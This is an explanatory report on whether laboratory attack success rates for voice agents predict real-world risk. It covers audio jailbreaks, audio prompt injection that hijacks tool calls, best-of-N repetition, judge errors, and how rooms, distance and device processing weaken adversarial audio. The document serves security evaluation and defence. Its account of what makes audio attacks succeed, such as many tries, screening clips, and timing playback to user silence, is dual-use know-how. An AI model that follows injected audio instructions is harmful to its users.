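# How well laboratory attack success rates predict real-world risk for voice agents

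## Voice agents and the route from a sound to an action

A voice agent is a system that takes spoken input, interprets it with a language model and can act on the result through tools. Depending on the tools, it may send a message, make a payment, look up a customer's record or unlock a door. Earlier voice assistants mostly matched speech to a fixed set of commands, whereas a voice agent accepts open-ended requests and can do more with each tool its maker connects.

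Attackers can exploit that openness. Since 2023 security researchers have tested such systems, or the models inside them, by feeding them hostile audio and counting how often the attack works. The success rate is the share of attack trials that meet the tester's criterion. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a judge marks each response 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not, and the rate is the sum of the marks divided by the number of harmful requests. In most of these tests the model receives a sound file, whereas a product in a kitchen or a car gets its sound from a microphone. Several pieces of hardware and software, and often a person, stand between that microphone and any harm. How far a test's success rate applies to the product depends on what happens at those stages.

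### With and without a transcript

The older design for a voice agent is a pipeline. A speech recogniser turns the sound into a transcript, a language model works on the transcript, and a synthesiser speaks the reply. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that the separate modules lose acoustic information and add delay. The newer design uses an audio-language model, which takes audio as input without first transcribing it. Some of these models convert the sound into discrete units that they process alongside units of text. Others map acoustic features into the same numerical space as the text, which preserves more detail, and a few combine the two methods.

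In a pipeline, anything hidden in the sound can influence the language model only after the recogniser turns it into words, which a filter can check. An audio-language model receives accent, tone, music and background noise along with the words, and there is no transcript to check unless the designer adds one. In earlier studies that Feng and colleagues surveyed, spoken versions of text attacks did particularly well where the system exposed no transcription stage for inspection.

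### Products in late 2026

Google is moving its home speakers from Google Assistant to Gemini for Home. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* that common smart-home commands now run faster on it. On 28 October, Amazon (2026) announced an Echo Dot with a built-in hub that connects its assistant Alexa to lights, locks and thermostats. Amazon says hundreds of millions of people use the new Alexa.

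The main new voice agent on phones is Siri AI, which Apple (2026) introduced in June. It can search a user's messages, emails and photos and carry out actions across apps. The English beta began in September. Apple (2026) says Siri AI can also pay friends through Apple Cash from the Camera app.

Drivers in the United States are getting Gemini inside Google Maps on CarPlay, the system that puts an iPhone's apps on a car's screen (Dnistran, *Google Maps Is Getting Gemini AI In CarPlay*). Google is also extending Gemini's personalised help to Android Auto and to cars with Google software built in (Leong, 2026, *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto*). In August, Walford (2026) reported in *GM to Build It's Own AI in-Dash Assistant* that General Motors, which began rolling out Gemini earlier in the year, planned to add its own assistant alongside it.

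Call centres are less visible to the public, but their stakes may be the highest. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) describes banks that use voice agents to authenticate callers and answer account enquiries, and logistics companies that use them to coordinate dispatch. Platforms such as Microsoft Azure, Vapi and Pipecat supply the agents, which are built around audio-language models from OpenAI or Google.

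### One command from mouth to lock

Suppose someone in a kitchen asks a smart speaker to unlock the front door. The command passes through nine stages.

The first stage is the source, which is a mouth for an ordinary spoken command but more likely a loudspeaker for an attack. Loudspeakers reproduce some frequencies better than others. The sound then crosses the air, where it weakens with distance, reflects off walls and mixes with other sounds in the room. At the third stage a microphone converts it to a digital signal, which the device processes at the fourth. Amazon says a chip in the new Echo Dot filters out background noise and improves the detection of conversation. Oberoi (2026) noted in *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop* that Google improved the same stage in September with an update that helps Gemini for Home pick up speech in noisy rooms.

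The fifth stage is the wake word, the phrase that opens a session. An iPhone owner can start Siri AI by saying "Hey Siri", pressing the side button or swiping down on the screen, but a hostile sound can imitate only the spoken phrase.

The sound reaches the model only at the sixth stage. The model may run on the device, on a server or, as with Siri AI, on both. It interprets the request and, if a tool is needed, issues a tool call, a structured message that names the tool and supplies details such as which lock to open. The eighth stage is confirmation, which some agents require for some actions. In the Google demonstration that Dnistran describes, a driver asks about a park with a view, and Gemini names the park and adds, "Would you like me to navigate there?" The ninth stage is the action itself, such as opening the lock.

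Application guards are protections outside the model, such as wake words, confirmation steps, speaker checks, content filters and restrictions on tools.

Ordinary commands also fail along this route, which is why Google worked on the problem of noisy rooms. The benign baseline is how often the system acts correctly under the same conditions without an attack. Without this baseline, a tester whose attack failed cannot tell whether the device resisted the attack or could not make out speech at all.

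### Where the laboratory file enters

In a direct-to-model test, the attack reaches the model as a digital file, without passing through a loudspeaker, air or a microphone. It enters at the sixth of the nine stages, and studies differ in how many of the later ones they cover. Feng and colleagues tested only one stage. They turned written requests into synthetic speech, gave the audio to ten open models and had a language model judge the responses.

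Chen and colleagues went further by giving some of their models tools and counting how often a hijacked model made the tool call the attacker wanted. One model, Voxtral-Mini, often asked the user for confirmation before sending an email, which the researchers apparently had not planned for. Attacks that required the model to list the calendar and then email it to the attacker succeeded 59% of the time on Voxtral-Mini, compared with 95% and 83% on two other models.

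In the same study, Chen and colleagues also attacked models that Microsoft and Mistral host for developers. The heading for that part refers to them as commercial voice agents, which readers could easily mistake for finished products. The researchers sent the audio as files through a programming interface and used the same tool definitions as on their local models. They state that they examined no integrated platforms or devices.

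In an over-the-air test, a loudspeaker plays the attack and a microphone picks it up, which restores part of the missing route. The microphone may still be the tester's own and feed a bare model, so the test may leave out the product's noise filter, wake word or confirmation step. The end-to-end success rate covers the whole route, because it is the share of attempts on the complete deployed system that end in the harmful action. Published end-to-end rates are harder to find. Li and colleagues compared four earlier benchmarks for audio-language models and found that none covered the full agent pipeline or gave the agent access to outside services and databases.

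### Two kinds of attacker

A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they know, what they can reach and what they want. Research on voice agents mainly uses two threat models, and the importance of the skipped stages differs greatly between them.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the model produce something it should refuse. In the ten-model test by Feng and colleagues, for example, the models gave an unsafe response 7.1% of the time on average when synthetic speech simply stated a harmful request, and 37.6% of the time when the request was wrapped in role-play or fiction. An attacker at home controls the whole session. They can submit the same file that worked in the laboratory if the product accepts uploads, or otherwise read the prompt aloud in a quiet room, close to the microphone, and try again if it fails. Because the attack consists of words,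 which any microphone good enough for everyday use will pick up, leaving the microphone out of the test makes little difference to the result for this attacker.

In an audio prompt injection, a third party puts instructions into sound that someone else's agent picks up. The agent's owner is present and innocent, so the attacker has to avoid being noticed and cannot choose what the owner will say. Chen and colleagues built such attacks and tested them on 13 models, with average success rates between 79% and 96% on user instructions not used to build the attacks. Their attacker needs white-box access, which includes the target model's internal parameters. An attacker with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, and has to hope that an attack made for one system will transfer to another. Chen and colleagues tested transfer on the hosted models from Microsoft and Mistral.

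The researchers disguised the injection as natural echo to make it less noticeable. They measured its relative strength with a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the level of a wanted sound with that of other sound, in decibels. They calculated the ratio within the audio file, treating the original recording with ordinary echo added as the signal and the attacker's alteration as the noise. For speech recordings, the ratio was about 29 decibels, so the alteration had roughly one eight-hundredth of the signal's power.

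Suppose that recording is in a podcast playing on a radio across the kitchen from a smart speaker. The faint alteration has to survive the radio's loudspeaker, the kitchen's real echo, the owner's voice and the device's noise filter, and something has to open a session. The published rates include none of this. If the owner instead uploads the same episode to an assistant and asks for a summary, the alteration reaches the model much as it did in the laboratory.

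A caller who impersonates a bank customer fits the scheme a little awkwardly. The impostor is the user of that session and can speak freely and change tactics, as a jailbreaker can, but the victim is someone who is not on the line, so the harm looks more like that of an injection.

### Ways to deliver the sound

Chen and colleagues list three situations in which an agent takes in audio from outsiders: media that users upload or refer to, online meetings with an AI assistant, and self-hosted agents that fetch files from web pages or messages on their own. The table adds telephone calls and sound in an open room, and orders the routes from the closest to a direct-to-model test to the furthest from it.

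| Delivery route | Example | What lies between the attacker's sound and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded or streamed media | A video or music clip that a user hands to an assistant, or a file that an agent fetches by itself | Possibly recompression by the hosting site; no loudspeaker, room or microphone |
| Meeting audio | A participant speaks or plays sound in a call that an assistant is recording | Conferencing software, and the participant's microphone unless they feed in a file |
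| Telephone line | A caller talks to a bank's automated agent | The handset, and the line's compression and limited frequency range |
| Room playback | A television or radio plays near a smart speaker | Loudspeaker, air, microphone, device processing and usually a wake word |

An attack's success rate therefore depends on the route as much as on the model. Threat realism is how closely a test's attacker, channel, device, guards and user match those of the deployed system. For example, a prompt injection test that supplies the attack as an audio file can have a realistic channel for an assistant that summarises uploaded files, but an unrealistic one for a smart speaker that listens through a microphone, even if both run the same model.

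### Three meanings of "predict"

People who ask whether a laboratory rate predicts risk may have any of three things in mind.

The most demanding meaning of prediction is level, where a rate of 60% in the laboratory means about 60% in use. Estimating how many incidents to expect requires this. A weaker meaning is ranking, where the system or attack with the higher laboratory rate also has the higher rate in use, even if the figures themselves are wrong. Ranking is enough for choosing between two models or deciding which attack to fix first. The third meaning is an upper bound, where the rate in use does not exceed the laboratory rate.

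Laboratory attack success rates can misstate the level of risk in use and still rank products correctly or give an upper bound. Three hypothetical products might have laboratory rates of 90%, 60% and 30%. If their rates in use are 9%, 6% and 3%, the laboratory rates are ten times too high, but the ranking is right and the upper bound holds. If the rates in use are 3%, 9% and 6%, the ranking is also wrong and only the upper bound holds. If the third product fails 40% of the time in use, the upper bound is wrong too.

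The upper bound is the most appealing of the three because a simple argument supports it. Let *a* be the chance that an attack reaches the model in working order, *m* the chance that the model then does what the attacker wants, and *g* the chance that the guards and the user then let the action through. The end-to-end success rate is *a* × *m* × *g*. For example, if *a* is 0.5, *m* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.25, the rate is 0.1. The rate cannot exceed *m*, because neither *a* nor *g* can exceed 1. A direct-to-model test appears to measure *m*, so its success rate appears to be a ceiling on the end-to-end rate.

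The weak point is that the laboratory does not measure the *m* in the formula. It measures one set of attacks under one set of rules, whereas a real attacker may change method after learning which conditions or guards they face. The simulated callers that Li and colleagues used could adapt to some extent, because a language model composed each new utterance in light of the whole conversation so far and could switch to a different pretext after a refusal. A benchmark that plays one recording and scores one reply does not let the attacker adapt, so the rate it produces could be too low for a product that holds long conversations. Even a valid upper bound may be of little use if it is as high as 96%, which rules out almost nothing. A bound of 2% would be very useful to whoever has to approve the product, if it held against a determined attacker.

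## What a published success rate counts

The people who run a test decide which outcome counts as a success, who or what checks for it, how many tries an attack gets, which recordings stay in the test and what total they divide by. Any one of these choices can change the success rate by tens of percentage points for the same model.

### The criterion

The simplest criterion counts an attack as successful when the model outputs the target words. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tried to make Qwen2-Audio output phrases such as "Hey Qwen, send money to X", and counted a success when the output matched the phrase exactly. The model had no way to send money, and the researchers acknowledge that their test leaves out wake-word detection and password checks. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only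 the Encoder* (2025) also counted matching text as success, with target phrases that included "Unlock the door". It added a useful control, random noise, which never produced any of the target phrases.

Sadasivan and colleagues also tested noise meant to garble a user's speech. They counted an attack as successful if the output's perplexity, which is roughly how improbable the output is under the model, exceeded a cut-off based on the values for clean speech. Their quieter noise succeeded 15.45% of the time with the cut-off at the 99th percentile of those values, and 32.95% of the time when the same outputs were judged against the 95th.

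Jailbreak studies look for a harmful answer, but they differ on how harmful it has to be. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) accepted any information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. In a later study, Feng and colleagues told their judge to look for content that was specific, actionable or directly useful. A vague but relevant paragraph might meet the first standard but not the second.

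For agents with tools, a tester can count tool calls. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, mixed hidden instructions into a user's speech, gave 11 models simulated tools and checked whether each model followed the user or the attacker. They warn that a tool call in this sandbox does not prove that a real deployment would carry out the action. None of these rates measures completed actions on a working system, which is the strictest criterion.

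### The judge

In jailbreak tests, another language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or more as a success. When people checked 180 of its verdicts, they found a false-positive rate of 1.7%. That hardly matters for an attack that works 90% of the time, but the measured success rate of plainly spoken harmful requests against GPT-4o-Audio was only 3.3%. If the same error rate applied there, about half of those successes could be mistakes by the judge.

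The strongest attack in the same benchmark, AdvWave, rewrites a request over as many as 30 rounds in response to a judge's comments. The same version of GPT-4o rewrote the requests, supplied the comments and scored the final answers, so each attack was tuned to the model that scored it. This may have inflated the average success rate of 96.2%, although the human check suggests that the effect is small.

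Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what judging errors do to a rate. Let *α* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The expected reported rate is then

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if *t* is 0.76 and *f* is 0.16 for the first system, and *t* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.30 for the second. A reader who knows *t* and *f* can recover the true rate by subtracting *f* from the reported rate and dividing the result by *t* − *f*. However, Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies rarely report how well the judge performs on each target model.

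### The denominator

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeeded. Hughes and colleagues, for example, tried each of 159 harmful requests up to 7,200 times and counted a request as a success if any try worked. A rate of 71% therefore means that 71% of the requests worked at least once, and most individual tries may have failed.

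A success rate also depends on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier text benchmark had listed as prohibited political activity. They found one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly acceptable. A model that helpfully answers the acceptable ones gets a worse safety score.

An average success rate can also hide wide variation between attack methods. The 69.10% that Liu and colleagues report for Gemini 3 Pro is a mean over ten ways of disguising the instruction, with individual rates from 16% to 92%. An attacker who knows this will pick the method that works 92% of the time, so the average is not an upper bound on an attacker's success rate.

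A success rate measured over few trials is consistent with a wide range of true rates. Ten successes in ten trials give a 95% interval from about 69% to 100%. The lower limit is the rate at which ten successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time, because 0.69 to the tenth power is about 0.025. A hundred successes in a hundred trials would raise the limit to 96%. By the same reasoning, an attack that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 31%.

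This interval assumes that the ten trials are independent samples of whatever the reader wants to know about. Sadasivan and colleagues made one clip for each test setting and ran it with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices. Their ten out of ten therefore measures how consistently the model responds to that one clip, not how often the attack succeeds with other clips or in other rooms. Suppose half of an attacker's clips always work and the other half never do, so the true success rate is 50%. Ten different clips will give about five successes, but one clip will give either all successes or none, no matter how many times it is run.

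*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) studies jailbreaks of text models and separates variation between altered versions of a harmful request from variation between reruns of the same version. It typically tests 100 versions of each request, with 300 reruns per version. The model has its own chance of failing on each version, so reruns of one version can estimate the chance for that version only. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) shows how much less often an audio attack can work outside its original conditions. Clips built around five user prompts worked at least 73% of the time on new prompts, while clips built around only one worked nearly 0% of the time.

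### The number of tries

If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that all *k* tries fail. An attack that works 1% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding within 20 tries and a 98% chance within 392.

An earlier study of text jailbreaks reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that the new method had 392 tries per request and the rival had one. They also repeated harmful requests 50 times each on Llama 2, without any jailbreak, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, though with a different judge. Repetition may therefore explain much of the success that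 had been credited to attack design.

The number of tries can also vary within a single benchmark. The table gives average success rates from JALMBench, where Peng and colleagues counted a request as a success for the attacker if any try worked.

| Attack | Tries per request | Average success rate over 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, spoken plainly | 1 | 21.5% |
| One spoken jailbreak template | 1 | 42.3% |
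| Preset audio edits | 18 | 45.4% |
| Persuasive rewordings | 40 | 90.4% |
| Random audio edits (best-of-N) | 600 | 54.2% |
| Rewriting with feedback (AdvWave) | Up to 30 rounds | 96.2% |

The number of tries is not the only factor, since 40 rewordings had a far higher success rate than 600 audio edits. But the table does not show how much of the gap between 21.5% and 90.4% comes from persuasion and how much from the 39 extra tries.

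Best-of-N jailbreaking relies on repetition more openly than the other methods. The attacker submits altered versions of a request until one works. For audio, Hughes and colleagues had people read 159 requests aloud, then varied features of the recordings such as speed, pitch and background noise. With up to 7,200 versions per request, the success rate ranged from 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 87% on the open model DiVA. After 500 tries on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate with altered recordings was 4.75 times the rate from repeating the original recording.

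Making many tries also raises the chance that a judge's mistake will be counted as a success. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would almost certainly do so at least once in 7,200 tries, and the request would then count as broken. To avoid this, Hughes and colleagues read every flagged answer themselves.

In the ten-model test by Feng and colleagues, trying 20 spoken versions of a request raised the success rate to 45.8%, from 7.1% for the plain request. Preparing and running the 20 versions took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 3 seconds for the plain one. Peng and colleagues also found that higher rates took longer. Rates above 60% typically took at least 100 seconds of processing per request, while about 40% was possible in around 10 seconds. The extra time is a minor drawback in a jailbreak, but 20 audible attempts would probably reveal an audio prompt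 injection.

### When the formula fails

The result from Feng and colleagues also shows that the formula can overestimate the success rate when *p* is an average. With *p* at 7.1% and *k* at 20, the formula gives 77%, but the measured rate was 45.8%. The likely reason is that some requests and models are much easier to break than others. Suppose 10 requests out of 100 succeed half the time and the other 90 never succeed. The average is 5%, so the formula predicts 64% after 20 tries, but the true rate can never exceed 10%. Whenever *p* differs between requests, using the average makes the predicted rate too high, even if the tries on each request are independent.

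Repeated attempts are often not independent. Feng and colleagues set their models to choose the most likely continuation every time, so repeating an identical clip would have barely raised the chance of success. In a real room, a loud fan could make every attempt fail. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than the formula predicts. A product that locks the session after three failures limits *k*, the number of attempts, to three.

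A better forecast lets the probability of success vary between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a separate group from the one behind the ten-model test) replaces the single *p* with a Beta distribution of probabilities. Under this assumption, the share of requests still unbroken after *N* tries shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−*a*, where *a* is smaller if more of the requests are very hard to break. If 40% of requests remain unbroken after 100 tries and *a* is 0.4, the forecast success rate after 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 84%. In tests on text jailbreaks, the method's forecasts from 100 tries missed the measured rate at 1,000 by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

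Biroli disputes the fixed exponent, arguing that it grows slowly with the number of tries, so a forecast that holds it constant will eventually be too low. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts from 1,000 tries were off by 4.6 points on average and were consistently too low for the models that ended with high rates, which fits Biroli's account. A tenfold extrapolation seems reasonable on this evidence, but a longer one depends heavily on assumptions about the hardest requests.

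The number of tries allowed can change which attack ranks higher. Feng, Liu and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that was weaker on a single try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. If real attackers can make dozens of tries, a developer who relies on a single-try benchmark would defend against the wrong attack first.

### Discarded recordings

Feng and colleagues left some recordings out of the count. They ran their clips through a speech recogniser and regenerated any with too many transcription errors, which for English meant errors in more than a quarter of the words. In a preliminary check, 39 of 40 English clips and 36 of 40 Italian ones passed, so this filter probably changed the results very little. An attacker could check clips the same way before using them.

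Discarding clips because the attack failed has a much larger effect. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 clips, finds that 100 work on an open model and sends only those to a commercial one, where 40 work. The success rate is 40% among the clips sent but 4% among all the clips made. The 40% figure is fair for an attacker who can screen clips the same way, as long as the report mentions the screening. It would be badly misleading as an estimate for an untested clip.

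A prompt that has worked once may not work reliably, even on the same model. Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had already worked and reran each one 100 times. The audio prompts produced a harmful answer in only 15% of the reruns.

### Why a weak model can look safe

An agent that cannot follow instructions will not follow an attacker's either, so a low attack success rate does not by itself show that an agent is safer. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest average attack success rate of the 11 models (26.95%) and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest (69.10%). With no attack present, however, Flash-Lite completed only 42% of ordinary instructions, while Gemini 3 Pro completed 93%.

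A rough correction is to divide the attack success rate by this benign baseline. The table shows the result for both models and two others from the same test.

| Model | Attack success rate | Ordinary instructions completed without an attack | First figure divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26.95% | 42.0% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.50% | 65.5% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.10% | 93.0% | 74% |
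| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 45.10% | 93.5% | 48% |

The gap between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro shrinks from 42 points to 10, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is now worse than both. Flash-Lite's apparent safety would also be of little use in practice, because few companies would ship an agent that fails on more than half of its ordinary tasks. A more capable replacement would probably have a higher attack success rate.

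Ability explains only part of the difference in attack success rates. Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed ordinary instructions as reliably as Gemini 3 Pro but followed the attacker's instructions much less often. It may really be more resistant, or these particular attacks may work poorly on it. The baseline isn't enough to determine which.

The division also relies on the attacker's instructions being as hard to hear and carry out as the user's, which nobody has shown. Liu and colleagues measured the baseline without the overlapping sound that accompanied the attacks. A closer control would be to play harmless speech over the user at the same volume as the attacks and count how many ordinary instructions still succeed.

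In JALMBench, two weak models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, also look safer than they are. They gave harmful answers far more often to typed requests than to spoken ones, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the models' poor handling of audio. If a developer improved that handling, the success rate for spoken requests could rise towards the rate for typed ones without any change in the model's tendency to refuse.

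### Comparing one study with another

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of success rates often do not support the conclusions people draw from them. They set two conditions for a sound comparison. First, the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. They liken comparing an attack allowed one try with an attack allowed 392 to judging a new medical treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix. Second, each rate must measure its quantity accurately, which requires suitable requests and a judge whose errors do not favour one side.

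The published success rates for audio best-of-N attacks don't show whether models have become safer or less safe, because the studies used different models, requests, judges and numbers of tries. Hughes and colleagues reported rates of 59% to 87% with 7,200 tries, Peng and colleagues later reported an average of 54.2% with 600, and Feng and colleagues then reported an average of 45.8% with 20.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts such criticisms but rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. For a given harm rate, one can calculate how much a test result should change someone's mind. If a model produces harm on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, a test of 138 independent prompts with no harmful output halves the odds of the higher rate, and 458 such prompts cut the odds to a tenth of their starting value. If the possible rates are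 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. Tests of ordinary size can therefore be informative about common failures and nearly useless for rare ones.

Kaur largely agrees with Chouldechova and colleagues about success rates themselves. An attack helps to tell safe models from unsafe ones only if its success rates on them differ, so one that works 90% of the time on both does not help. AdvWave's average success rate of 96.2% has this problem, because it leaves hardly any room for one model to do better than another.

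The two positions are compatible. Chouldechova and colleagues mainly object to comparing rates from tests with different rules, while Kaur's calculation applies to one test with fixed rules. The calculation also requires test inputs that represent what the system will receive in use. For a voice agent with a microphone, a test that feeds a thousand sound files directly to the model can be large enough for the calculation without meeting this requirement.

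## What distance, noise and microphones do to an attack

In a direct-to-model test, the model receives exactly the numbers stored in the sound file. When a loudspeaker plays the same file across a room, the microphone records different numbers. A short equation describes the change:

*y* = *h* ∗ *x* + *n*

Here *x* is the signal in the file, *y* is what the microphone records, and *n* is every other sound that reaches the microphone, such as a fan, a television or the user's voice. The letter *h* stands for the room's impulse response, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker made one extremely short click. The click arrives first by the direct path, followed by weaker copies that have bounced off walls, floor and furniture. The star means convolution: each sample in the file sets off its own scaled copy of that pattern of echoes, and the microphone records the sum of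 all the overlapping copies. For the sample at time *t*, this gives

*y*(*t*) = Σ *h*(*k*) *x*(*t* − *k*) + *n*(*t*),

where the sum runs over every delay *k*.

Suppose a room has a single reflection, which arrives 10 milliseconds after the direct sound at half its amplitude. A 100-hertz tone repeats every 10 milliseconds, so the reflection lines up with the direct sound and raises the total to 1.5 times the direct sound's amplitude. At 150 hertz, the reflection is half a cycle out of step, so it partly cancels the direct sound and halves the amplitude. Two tones that were equally strong in the file now differ by about 9.5 decibels. Similar peaks and dips run through the whole spectrum, and moving the loudspeaker shifts them to other frequencies.

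Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) used this model in *IMPERIO* to prepare attacks on a speech recogniser. They point out that an attacker can hardly ever predict *h* exactly, because it depends on the size of the room, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, the walls, the furniture and the people present.

### Distance and background noise

Sound weakens with distance because it spreads over a larger area. Without reflections, the level falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The table applies this to an attack that measures 65 decibels half a metre from the loudspeaker. The last two columns give the attack's signal-to-noise ratio at the device's microphone, one against 45 decibels of room noise and the other against a user's voice that measures 60 decibels there.

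| Distance from loudspeaker | Attack level | Ratio to room noise | Ratio to user's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 65 dB | 20 dB | 5 dB |
| 1 m | 59 dB | 14 dB | −1 dB |
| 2 m | 53 dB | 8 dB | −7 dB |
| 4 m | 47 dB | 2 dB | −13 dB |

At 4 metres, the attack audio is still about one and a half times as powerful as the room noise, but only a twentieth as powerful as the user's voice. Conditions are therefore much worse for an audio prompt injection that has to play while the user is talking than for one that can play when the user is silent.

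These levels are for the whole recording, and a hidden alteration is fainter. The echo-disguised injections described earlier were about 29 decibels below the speech that carried them. If that speech reaches a microphone half a metre away at 65 decibels, the alteration arrives at 36, which is 9 decibels below the room noise. At 4 metres it is 27 decibels below. The model might still pick it up if the noise is mostly at other frequencies, but the signal-to-noise ratio is poor.

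Ordinary speech can still be transcribed accurately after it is played through a loudspeaker. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) played 100 spoken sentences to smartphones indoors and transcribed the recordings. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct text, was 7.45%. It was 78.23% with an attack meant to garble the transcript. That attack could succeed by producing any wrong words, while an attacker who wants a particular command has to produce particular words. The phones also faced the loudspeaker, and the paper left other distances, rooms and noise levels for later work.

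### Reflections

In a real room, the sound level usually falls by less than 6 decibels per doubling of distance. The direct sound weakens with distance, but reflected sound is roughly equally strong throughout the room, so it makes up most of what a microphone receives far from the loudspeaker. Nave's *Measured Sound in a Room* gives levels of 81.5 decibels at 64 centimetres from a loudspeaker and 68.8 at 512 centimetres, a fall of 12.7 decibels over three doublings, where the 6-decibel rule predicts 18. With the same fall, the attack in the table would reach 4 metres at about 52 decibels, which is about 7 decibels above the room noise instead of 2.

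A spoken command benefits from the extra sound level because speech remains intelligible with moderate echo. An attack that depends on a finely tuned change to the waveform also becomes louder, but the reflections distort that change.

In *Metamorph*, Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020) separated the causes of failure for one such attack, which worked as a file on the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. Lowering the volume did not weaken the attack, because the recogniser evens out the level of its input. They then played it through a high-quality loudspeaker half a metre from several phones, in a chamber that absorbs reflections. Every transcript contained wrong characters, so the phones' uneven sensitivity to different frequencies was enough to break the attack. The attack never worked at 8 metres in an office, where reflections were stronger relative to the direct sound.

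In the noise tests, the attack was digitally mixed with voices, music and engine sounds. Nearly all the target characters were recognised when the attack was more than 26 decibels above the noise. With voices as the noise, that share dropped rapidly between 26 and 22 decibels. The attack in the distance table is only 20 decibels above the noise at half a metre, so an attack as fragile as the one in the noise tests could already start to fail at that distance.

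An attacker who prepares for these distortions can do much better. Chen, Shangguan and colleagues designed an attack to withstand 370 measured impulse responses, none of them from the rooms where they tested it. In an office, the attack produced the complete target phrase more than 90% of the time at distances of up to 6 metres. They had white-box access to the recogniser, and they say the attack mainly suits quiet places with a signal-to-noise ratio above 25 decibels.

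An earlier version of their attack shows how the success criterion can exaggerate the effect of distance. Between 1 and 2 metres, the share of phrases that were entirely correct fell sharply, although about 90% of the characters were still right. A test that requires an exact match would count far fewer successes at 2 metres, but an audio-language model that can guess a slightly garbled word from its context might still follow the command.

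Longer reverberation generally hinders attacks, but not in every comparison. Schönherr and colleagues measured reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fall by 60 decibels, and the word error rate of the recogniser's output against the attacker's target phrase. When they raised their laboratory's reverberation time from 0.42 to 0.65 seconds, the error rate of their most robust attack rose from 33.3% to 68.7%. Yet among three other rooms, the lecture room had the longest reverberation time and the lowest error rate, 40%, while the office had the highest error rate, 74%. Only one or two of the 20 clips produced the exact phrase in each of these three rooms, so a different set of clips might have changed the order.

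### Timing

Recognisers cut incoming audio into short windows, and an attacker in a room cannot control where the cuts fall. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) played each attack clip ten times from a portable speaker to a laptop. The clip that allowed for the room, the devices and the timing worked four times. The clip that ignored the devices worked twice, the one that ignored the timing worked once, and the one that ignored the room never worked. The gap between four successes and two is weak evidence that allowing for the devices helps, but the room clearly mattered, because ignoring it raised the share of wrong speech sounds from 3% to 91%. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) found in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* that a simulated room may still be a poor substitute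 for a real one.

An attacker can fit an alteration to the whole of a recorded sentence, but with live speech the alteration has to start before the user finishes the sentence. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) say in *Hearing the Unspoken* that this significantly limits attacks on real-time recognisers. Their own attack partly overcomes this limit by using a language model to predict the user's next words.

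### What the device does to the sound

The device usually processes the microphone signal before the model receives it. The table lists the common processing steps and the kinds of attack that each tends to weaken or leave unaffected.

| Step | What it does | Tends to harm | Tends to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker and microphone response | Strengthens some frequencies and weakens others | Finely tuned alterations | Spoken commands |
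| Automatic gain | Turns quiet input up and loud input down | A quiet attack just after a loud sound | Most attacks, since attack and noise change together |
| Noise suppression | Reduces sounds that do not resemble speech | Faint or noise-like alterations | Spoken commands |
| Echo cancellation | Removes the device's own playback from its microphone signal | Attacks in media that the device itself is playing | Attacks from any other loudspeaker |
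| Beamforming | Combines several microphones to favour one direction | Sound from a different direction than the user | Sound from the user's direction, or speech while the user is silent |
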